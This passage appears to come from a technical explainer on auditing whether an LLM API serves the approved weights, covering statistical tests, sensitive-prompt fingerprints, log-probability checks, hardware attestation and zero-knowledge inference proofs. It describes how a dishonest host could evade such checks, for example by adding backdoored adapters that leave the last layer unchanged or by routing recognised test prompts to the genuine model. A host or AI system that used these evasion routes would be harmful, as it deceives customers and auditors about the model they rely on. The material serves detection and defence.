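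This test is weak for the modifications that matter most here. An adapter that changes only attention matrices leaves the last matrix unchanged, so the image stays the same. The customer would see the same pattern as after a harmless edit to the hidden prompt. Finlayson and colleagues also propose looking for a low-rank change in the image, but this works only if the adapter modifies the last matrix, and they had no efficient algorithm for finding such a change. Cai and colleagues consider the whole approach impractical for customers because no well-known provider returns full log-probabilities.

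### Linking a file to an answer

A provider could avoid these limits by publishing a hash of its weights or letting an auditor run any of the white-box checks on the checkpoint. But the auditor would have checked a stored file, and nothing yet shows that the process answering customers uses that file. This is known as the binding problem.

Suppose a hosting company shows an auditor the 16-bit checkpoint from the earlier example, and its hash matches the approved one. A customer's request could still go wrong in several ways:

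- The server may have loaded a different file.
- It may have loaded the approved file and then rounded the weights to save memory.
- It may apply a separate adapter to this customer's requests and no one else's.
- The provider may send some requests to another server with another model.

If two of the company's ten servers run a 4-bit copy of the model and the servers share requests evenly, a customer who sends 50 requests should expect about ten answers from that unapproved copy. The published hash would still match the file the auditor saw.

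Providers have ordinary reasons to do some of these things. Compressed models are cheaper to run, and Cai and colleagues note that a busy provider may reroute requests to a less loaded variant. A dishonest provider could also recognize common test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Users could not detect any of this from the model name in the response, because the provider's software fills it in.

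A model can also behave differently on different platforms under the same name. GPT-5.6 has a "pro" setting that makes it reason for longer before answering. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to several hosts, this setting works through OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure but has no effect through Amazon Bedrock, even though Bedrock accepts the request. A customer could easily mistake this difference in processing for a difference in weights.

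To solve the binding problem, a provider would need evidence that ties the particular answer to everything the process loaded. Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs are two attempts to supply that evidence.

### Three hosting arrangements

How much is missing depends on who holds the weights and who runs the servers.

| Arrangement | Does the person checking have reference weights? | Can they see the served copy? |
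|---|---|---|
| Customer using an open-weight model on another company's servers | Yes | No |
| Customer using a closed model | No | No |
| Owner whose model runs on another company's servers | Yes | Only if the host allows it |

A customer of a hosted open-weight model can download the published checkpoint and compute any fingerprint of it. They can't compare that fingerprint with one from the host's model, because the API doesn't expose the weights, so the host could be serving any of the four candidates in the earlier example. The customer can, however, run the published model and compare its answers or log-probabilities with the host's. This makes it the easiest of the three cases for an ordinary customer to investigate.

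A customer of a closed model has no trusted copy to run either, so they cannot compare log-probabilities with one, as Cai and colleagues point out. The customer can record answers when approving the model and look for changes later, but this only shows whether the service still behaves as it did then. A published hash would also be of limited use, because without a copy the customer couldn't calculate it independently and could only see whether the provider kept reporting the same value.

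An owner that outsources hosting is better placed to check the model than its customers are, because it has the original weights and can negotiate for the right to inspect the servers. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is also available through Amazon Bedrock, and AWS's *Request and Response* documents its settings there. Customers usually don't have the weights and can't negotiate for inspection, so they still can't check the model this way.

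An owner could also test whether a model's output lies on the ellipse described in Finlayson and colleagues' 2025 paper. Anyone who has the last layer can easily calculate the ellipse, and the test needs only one full list of log-probabilities. In their experiments, the ellipse distinguished the final checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B from the one just before it. Outsiders would find it very hard to forge outputs that lie on the ellipse, but a host that has the owner's weights can produce genuine ones whenever it expects a test. The ellipse also depends only on the final normalization and the last matrix, so a host could merge an adapter into the attention layers or quantize everything before the last layer, and every output would still pass.

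## What can be checked when the weights are withheld

A customer with only API access can test whether a hosted model behaves like the approved model on the prompts tried. These tests are cheap but often fail to detect an 8-bit copy. A provider can offer stronger evidence by running the model on hardware that reports what it loaded, or by attaching a cryptographic proof to each answer. In a prototype from November 2026, the proofs took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary prompt processing.

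### Comparing samples of text

A company with a trusted copy of an open-weight model may want to know whether a hosting service runs the same model. Cai and colleagues treat this as a statistical question of whether the service gives each possible answer the same probability as the trusted copy does. The company can't see these probabilities in full, so it has to infer them from samples.

One approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sources apart. In earlier work, such classifiers distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of one series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could recognize 8-bit copies, training them on 10,000 answers from each version of four models. Across eight copies and four classifiers, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Questioning the models didn't help either.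 Their answers usually identified their family or developer, but direct questions about size or quantization got correct answers less than 5% of the time.

Another method, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares whole sets of answers. It measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token, then computes

MMD² = (average within set 1) + (average within set 2) − 2 × (average between the sets)

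If pairs of answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, and pairs with one answer from each set match at 11, MMD² is 12 + 12 − 2 × 11 = 2. To check whether 2 is unusually large, the test shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates MMD² each time. It reports a difference if fewer than 5% of the shuffles reach 2.

Cai and colleagues applied this test to answers of up to 50 tokens on 25 prompts. It detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. It did better on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but only when the 8-bit copy supplied most of the answers. When the copy supplied 20% of them, detection fell to about 5%. A service with compressed copies on two of its ten servers would therefore usually pass.

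Benchmark scores are also an unreliable way to detect quantization. An 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 77.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 78.2% for the original. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the copy scored higher, with 33.2% against 29.6%. Some differences were larger, such as Llama-3-8B's fall from 20.4% to 15.2% on mathematics problems. But a high temperature setting, which makes answers more random, can also lower a score, and a customer may not know what temperature the service uses.

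A simple calculation shows why sampled text reveals so little. Suppose quantization raises the probability of one next token from 0.50 to 0.51. To have an 80% chance of noticing this, with a 5% false-alarm rate, a tester would need about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 15,000

answers to that one prompt. Pooling many prompts helps only if the tester can combine shifts that go in different directions.

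Collecting more answers also makes harmless differences easier to detect. Cai and colleagues note that the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two instances of the same model can be quite large, even when one runs at a reputable provider, because their serving software differs. A threshold loose enough to accept those differences will also accept many quantized copies.

### Ranking answers against a local copy

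Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, also compare an API with an authentic copy that the tester runs locally, but they use ranks. A test of this kind works as follows:

1. Send a prompt to the API and keep its answer.
2. Have the local copy answer the same prompt several times, with the same sampling settings.
3. Give every answer a number by the same rule, such as how probable the local copy finds its words.
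4. Record where the API's answer ranks among the local ones.
5. Repeat with many prompts and check whether the ranks are evenly spread.

If the API runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same source, so every rank is equally likely. With nine local answers per prompt there are ten possible ranks, and over 100 prompts each should come up about ten times. Suppose the API's answer ranks lowest 25 times and the other nine ranks share the remaining 75 equally. The usual chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences from ten and divides by ten, is 25.0. This is above 16.9, the limit for a 5% false-alarm rate, so it counts as a difference. If the API's answer had ranked lowest only 20 times, with the other ranks again equal, the statistic would be 11.1 and the service would pass.

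The method needs only one API answer per prompt, because the tester can generate the comparison answers locally. It compares only answers to the same prompt, since scores might differ greatly between prompts. Its weakness is the scoring rule, because two models can give answers that differ in content but are equally probable, and the ranks would still be even.

Zhu and colleagues tried their test on quantized models, harmful fine-tunes, models with added jailbreak prompts (instructions meant to get around a model's safety training) and complete replacements. With a limited number of queries, it consistently detected more of these changes than earlier methods. It needs an authentic copy of the original model, so customers of closed models can't use it.

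### Prompts that react to small changes

A model's owner can help those customers by finding prompts whose answers are likely to change if the weights change even slightly. The owner needs the weights to find these prompts, but a customer can then send the prompts through an ordinary API. ESF, from Bai and colleagues, and RESF, from Hu and colleagues, both work this way, with a trusted third party storing the prompts and giving them out for testing.

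ESF looks for prompts that produce long activation vectors near the end of the model. If a matrix *W* turns activations **a** into scores *W***a**, then changing the matrix by Δ*W* changes the scores by Δ*W***a**, so doubling the length of **a** doubles the effect of the same change. This argument holds less strictly for current models, which normalize their activations at several points, but in an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B the sensitivity of the last layer still rose with activation length. Measuring length takes much less computation than calculating the sensitivity itself, which would require second derivatives.

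The software gradually adjusts each prompt to increase the magnitude of its activations. It then selects a set of prompts whose activations lie far apart, which makes it more likely that at least one prompt will react to any given change in the model. For chosen positions in each answer, the owner records every token the original model might plausibly produce. If the hosted model returns a token outside that list, the check reports tampering.

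With five prompts, ESF detected at least 99.2% of altered models in tests that covered fine-tuning, compression and backdoors. Using several prompts also raises the risk of a false alarm, because a model fails if it returns even one unexpected token. If an unaltered model had a 1% chance of failing each prompt, it would fail at least one of five independent prompts 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9% of the time.

RESF tries to avoid prompts whose answers vary a lot in the original model. It measures this variation by the entropy *H* of the next-token probabilities. A prompt *x* is sensitive if small changes to the weights θ would change its entropy a lot, so RESF looks for prompts that maximize

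‖∇_θ *H*(*x*)‖ − λ*H*(*x*)

where λ sets how strongly it penalizes variation. It first optimizes a prompt made of continuous numbers, which no user could type, and then searches for real tokens that keep the effect.

Hu and colleagues set too low a bound on how often the original model will choose a token other than its most likely one. Their bound is *H*/ln|*V*|, where *H* is the entropy and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, *H* is 0.325, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens gives a bound of 2.8%, but the second token appears 10% of the time. A bound that always holds is 1 − e^(−*H*), which is 28% here. Low entropy still reduces false alarms, but by less than the paper's formula implies.

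RESF's full test doesn't treat every departure as tampering. It sends each prompt repeatedly and applies two rules. One reports tampering if a token from outside the recorded list appears too early. The other checks whether a different temperature could explain the answers. If the original probabilities are *p*ᵢ, lowering the temperature changes them to

*p*ᵢ^β / (*p*₁^β + … + *p*_K^β), with β ≥ 1

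Suppose the original model answers "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. With β = 2, these become 78%, 20% and 2%. Temperature never changes their order, so if a service returns "Sure" clearly more often than "Yes", something else must have changed. The test divides a chosen false-alarm limit, such as 5%, among its repeated checks to keep the overall false-alarm rate within that limit.

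With five prompts, RESF detected a minimal LoRA fine-tune with up to 98.80% accuracy, which is a best result and not an average over all adapters. Accuracy with ordinary text was near chance. RESF did better because its prompts were chosen with access to the weights.

This sensitivity creates extra work for a company that approves several versions of a model. ESF counts compression as tampering, so an approved 4-bit copy would need its own prompts and recorded answers. Prompts that react to small weight changes might also react to differences in GPU arithmetic, so it would help the owner to test them on the serving software that customers will use.

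### Log-probabilities

APIs that return log-probabilities make small changes much easier to detect. The shift from 0.50 to 0.51, which took about 15,000 sampled answers to detect, changes the token's log-probability by 0.02. One query can reveal it if numerical noise in the service's computation is small enough.

When Cai and colleagues ran the same models under two programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, and on two kinds of NVIDIA GPU, the A100 and the H100, the log-probabilities differed within the first 20 tokens. Commercial services add more variation because they process many customers' requests together. Cai and colleagues consider comparing log-probabilities the strongest of the software tests. They found it sensitive enough to reveal quantization, but not accurate enough to establish which model an API is running.

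Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, ask how much an auditor can learn without choosing the prompts. Their lineage check needs the log-probability of each returned token. The auditor compares the log-probabilities that the service and the known model assign to the same text. If the service assigns three tokens a total log-probability of −2.0 and the known model assigns them −2.1, the gap is small, as one would expect if the two models were closely related.

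The evaluation covered 182 model variants from six families. The method recognized descendants with an AUC between 0.85 and 1.00, even though the non-descendants belonged to the same family. At 0.85, it would rank a random non-descendant above a random descendant about 15% of the time. It couldn't identify which derivative the service ran or reconstruct a family tree, and hostile system prompts defeated it. The signal disappeared without log-probabilities, though comparing text could still help when the auditor knew the prompts.

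Kim and Lee therefore recommend this evidence for screening and advise against treating it as proof. But providers need to return only one log-probability per token, which avoids the longer lists that made it easier to recover a model's last layer.

A customer who keeps a closed model's answers from the time of approval can also keep the log-probabilities of those answers and compare them with later ones. Averaging over repeated calls reduces random variation. If a log-probability varies between calls with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average of 100 independent calls has a standard error of 0.002, so a lasting shift of 0.01 would be clear. A new GPU or a software update could cause such a shift as easily as a new adapter could. The customer would know that something had changed but would have to ask the provider what.

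### What a passed test means

Passing any of these tests means the service behaved similarly to the reference on the inputs tested. How far the result extends to other inputs depends on how the tester chose the prompts. If 300 randomly chosen requests produce no unacceptable answers, the rate of such answers in similar traffic is probably below 1%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for false matches. The result would be little evidence against a backdoor whose trigger wasn't in any of the 300 requests. ESF and RESF might still catch the backdoor, because changes in the weights can alter the model's answers to their prompts even when the prompts don't contain the trigger.

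A provider might also treat test queries differently from ordinary ones, which is why Zhu and colleagues designed theirs not to stand out.

### Checking the activations behind an answer

An auditor who has the weights can come much closer to checking them if the provider records some information about the model's activations. *TOPLOC* compresses the activations behind an answer into a locality-sensitive hash, which, unlike a cryptographic hash, changes only slightly when its input does and so can tolerate small differences in arithmetic. The auditor runs the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the hash. This is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all its tokens at once.

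Storing one 4,096-number activation vector per token for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct takes 262 kilobytes per 32 tokens. *TOPLOC* reduces this to 258 bytes. In its tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms, and worked across several types of GPU. If that result holds more widely, it would solve much of the problem that Cai and colleagues found with text and log-probabilities, at least for open-weight models.

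CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, is also for open-weight models. The provider still serves answers on ordinary GPUs but commits to how it produced them, so a client can audit them afterwards. A commitment is a published cryptographic value that fixes some data without revealing it, so the provider can't change the data later without being detected.

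### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an area isolated from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. When the program starts, the hardware hashes what it has loaded and signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer checks the signature, compares the hashes with the approved ones, and then sends requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the isolated area.

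This addresses the binding problem, because the evidence comes from the machine that answers the requests. But if the hashes cover only the serving software and the base weights, and the software can load an adapter later, the third suspect in the earlier example would still pass. The safest arrangement is attested software that refuses any weights, adapters or settings not on an approved list.

Cai and colleagues measured how much attested hardware slows Llama-3-8B on one H100. With one request at a time, output fell 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a commercial service runs, it fell 3%. The wait for the first token rose 16%, to 79 milliseconds.

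Customers still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and whoever wrote the attested software, and they need to know which hashes to expect. Cai and colleagues suggest open-source serving software, which outsiders could inspect and hash themselves, and a way to distribute or verify the hashes of the weights. They think the main obstacle is getting providers to adopt the system. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents tools for protecting model weights and users' data on servers. A provider that adopts such hardware for secrecy would still have to give customers the signed reports before they could check a model.

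### From a commitment to a proof

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the server's hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a research prototype called FlashProve on November 2. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a type of proof that is short, can be checked without interacting with the prover, and reveals nothing about the secret data behind it, in this case the weights.

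Proofs like this depend on the fact that checking a calculation can be far cheaper than doing it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. Repeating the multiplication by the standard method takes about 69 billion individual products. A checker can instead pick a random vector **r** and test whether

*A*(*B***r**) = *C***r**

This check takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail it if the entries of **r** come from a large enough range. A zkSNARK applies more elaborate random checks to a whole calculation and also hides the matrices.

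The FlashProve team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of them for any one token. The process has four steps, with figures from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte file.
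2. The provider answers a request.
3. The prover works through the calculation for that prompt and answer, loading the weights onto a GPU one segment at a time, and produces a proof of about 18.8 megabytes for a 1,024-token request.
4. The customer's software checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and needs neither a GPU nor the weights.

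The check fails if the answer doesn't follow from the committed weights, regardless of which machine the provider used. A provider that ran a cheaper model could pass only if that model happened to give the answer the committed model would have given.

One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second, so proving a full 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds of GPU time. The overhead per GPU, compared with vLLM running the same model at 8-bit precision, was about 72 times across the runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison covers only prompt processing. Generating an answer token by token is slower than reading a prompt, so the overhead on a complete request would probably be smaller.

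A customer can get useful evidence by asking for proofs of a random sample of answers. Suppose a provider uses another model for 2% of its answers and the customer, after receiving the answers, picks 100 at random to be proved. The chance that at least one comes from the other model is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If the provider had to prove its answers to only 1% of all requests, the average overhead would be slightly less than that of processing every prompt a second time.

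Earlier systems were much slower. VerInf, one of them, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, or 51 seconds per token, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code. Attestable's system accepts up to about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. It also rounds matrix multiplications to integers.

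FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which rules out most long conversations and documents. It works only with mixture-of-experts models and hides the weights but not the architecture. Infobae adds that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk this version of FlashProve doesn't address.

Checking a proof also requires some trust in the software. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's security properties and to write a slow reference verifier. The fast C++ verifier has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. Someone still has to confirm by hand that the statements proved in Lean describe the protocol in the paper.

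### Why ordinary replies did not match

FlashProve also scored 192 replies that conventional floating-point software had generated with Maverick. None matched the integer model's most likely token at every position. FlashProve didn't run the full cryptographic check on these replies, but they would all have failed it under the strict rule.

Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has the same result. Adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPUs split long sums among thousands of processing units, and the order can vary with the hardware, the software and the number of requests in progress.

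Integer addition gives the same total in any order, which suits a proof that has to specify one exact result. But converting a model to integers changes how its calculations are rounded, so the integer version is a slightly different model. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one ranks higher.

When a reply must match completely, a single differing token makes it fail. If the two versions agreed on 97% of tokens, independently at each position, a 200-token reply would match completely with a probability of 0.97²⁰⁰, or 0.2%. Among 192 such replies, the expected number of complete matches is 0.4. The result is therefore compatible with two models that agree on almost every token, and is no evidence that anyone substituted another model.

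FlashProve has a more flexible policy that lets an answer differ from the most likely tokens within set limits. This policy could accept conventional replies or randomly sampled ones, but Ticong notes that acceptance then doesn't prove how the text was generated. The wider the limits, the more answers from other models will also pass.

Under the strict policy, a provider would have to serve the integer model's own answers. The tested version of Maverick has 4-bit weights and integer arithmetic, so a company that had approved only a 16-bit checkpoint would have to approve this version and its commitment separately.

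Customers also need to get the commitment from someone they trust. If the provider supplies both the proof and the only copy of the commitment, customers learn that the answers came from one fixed model but not which one. An evaluator who has examined the weights could confirm that the commitment matches them. The proof must also authenticate the whole reply. FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, but checking every reply token made no measurable difference to speed.

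### Proving the limits of a change

A provider may have a legitimate reason to modify an approved model. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) describes proofs that a modification stays within agreed limits. The base model's provider and the company that fine-tunes it each publish a commitment to their weights. The proof then shows that the difference between the two sets of weights is small, has low rank or affects only a few weights, without revealing either set.

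To prove that a change is small, the prover multiplies each entry of Δ*W* by a random +1 or −1 and adds up the results. For example, a change with entries 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0 has a Frobenius norm of 0.3. The signs +, −, +, + give a total of 0.5, and the signs +, +, +, − give 0.1. The average of the squared total over all possible signs is 0.09, the square of the norm. A large change therefore tends to produce large totals, however many weights it is spread over.

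The prover commits to the total for each set of signs. It then proves in zero knowledge that the total comes from the two committed models and lies within a threshold. For a size limit ε, *m* sets of signs and a chance δ of rejecting an honest prover, the threshold is

τ = ε√(2 ln(2*m*/δ))

With 100 sets of signs and δ = 1%, the threshold is 4.45ε, so a change just over the limit will probably pass. If each total is roughly Gaussian, a change 20% over the limit would fail only about 2% of the time. One at twice the limit would fail 93% of the time, and one at three times the limit almost always. A company that uses this protocol should therefore set the limit well below the largest change it is willing to accept.

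It should also check which norm the limit refers to. Shang and Chen define the permitted size by the largest singular value of the change, but the random totals measure the Frobenius norm, which can be up to 64 times as large for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A change within the written limit could therefore fail the test if it is spread over many directions.

For low rank, the method turns each matrix into a polynomial in two variables. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 6) becomes

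1 + 2*y* + 3*x* + 6*xy* = (1 + 3*x*)(1 + 2*y*)

The polynomial factors into one part that contains only *x* and one that contains only *y* because the matrix has rank 1. If the 6 were a 5, it would not factor this way. A matrix of rank *r* gives a sum of *r* such products. The verifier tests the claimed sum at random points, where two different polynomials are very unlikely to agree. In Shang and Chen's example, a policy allows LoRA updates of rank 4 or less, so a provider that had inserted a backdoor with a rank-20 change would fail the check.

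Merging an adapter rounds the weights, so the difference between the two stored files no longer has exactly rank 4. A strict rank proof therefore suits a separate adapter better than a merged one. A size limit can allow for rounding, but it also admits any other change of that size, and even a very small change can alter behavior. Shang and Chen acknowledge that their proofs certify only the change in the weights and do not replace behavioral testing.

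These proofs compare two committed models, so they don't show which one answered a customer. In principle, they could be combined with proofs of inference. The first proof would show that a modified model stays within the permitted distance of the approved base, and the second would tie each answer to that modified model. Both would have to refer to the same weights in the same numerical format.

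### How the methods compare

A customer can run text tests without the provider's help, and can compare log-probabilities if the API returns them. ESF and RESF depend on the model's owner, which may not be the company hosting the model. The remaining methods need the provider's cooperation.

| Method | What it requires | What it binds | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison, including the rank-based test | API access and a trusted local copy | Nothing; it compares behavior on the tested prompts | That other requests get the same model |
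| ESF and RESF | API access and prompts the owner made using the weights | Nothing; it compares answers to sensitive prompts | The owner, the keeper of the prompts, and that other requests get the same model |
| Log-probability comparison | Returned log-probabilities, plus a reference model or earlier records | Nothing; it compares probabilities on the tested text | The reported numbers and the stability of the serving software |
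| *TOPLOC* | Hashes of activations, and an auditor who has the weights | Each checked answer to a model, within a numerical tolerance | The auditor and the choice of tolerance |
| Hardware attestation | Suitable hardware and known hashes | The running server to the software and weights it loaded | The manufacturer and the attested software |
| FlashProve | An integer version of the model and a trusted commitment | The checked tokens to the committed weights | The source of the commitment and the verification software |
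| Fine-tuning integrity proofs | Commitments to the base and modified models | The modified weights to the base, within set limits | The base commitment, the public randomness, and that the server runs the modified model |
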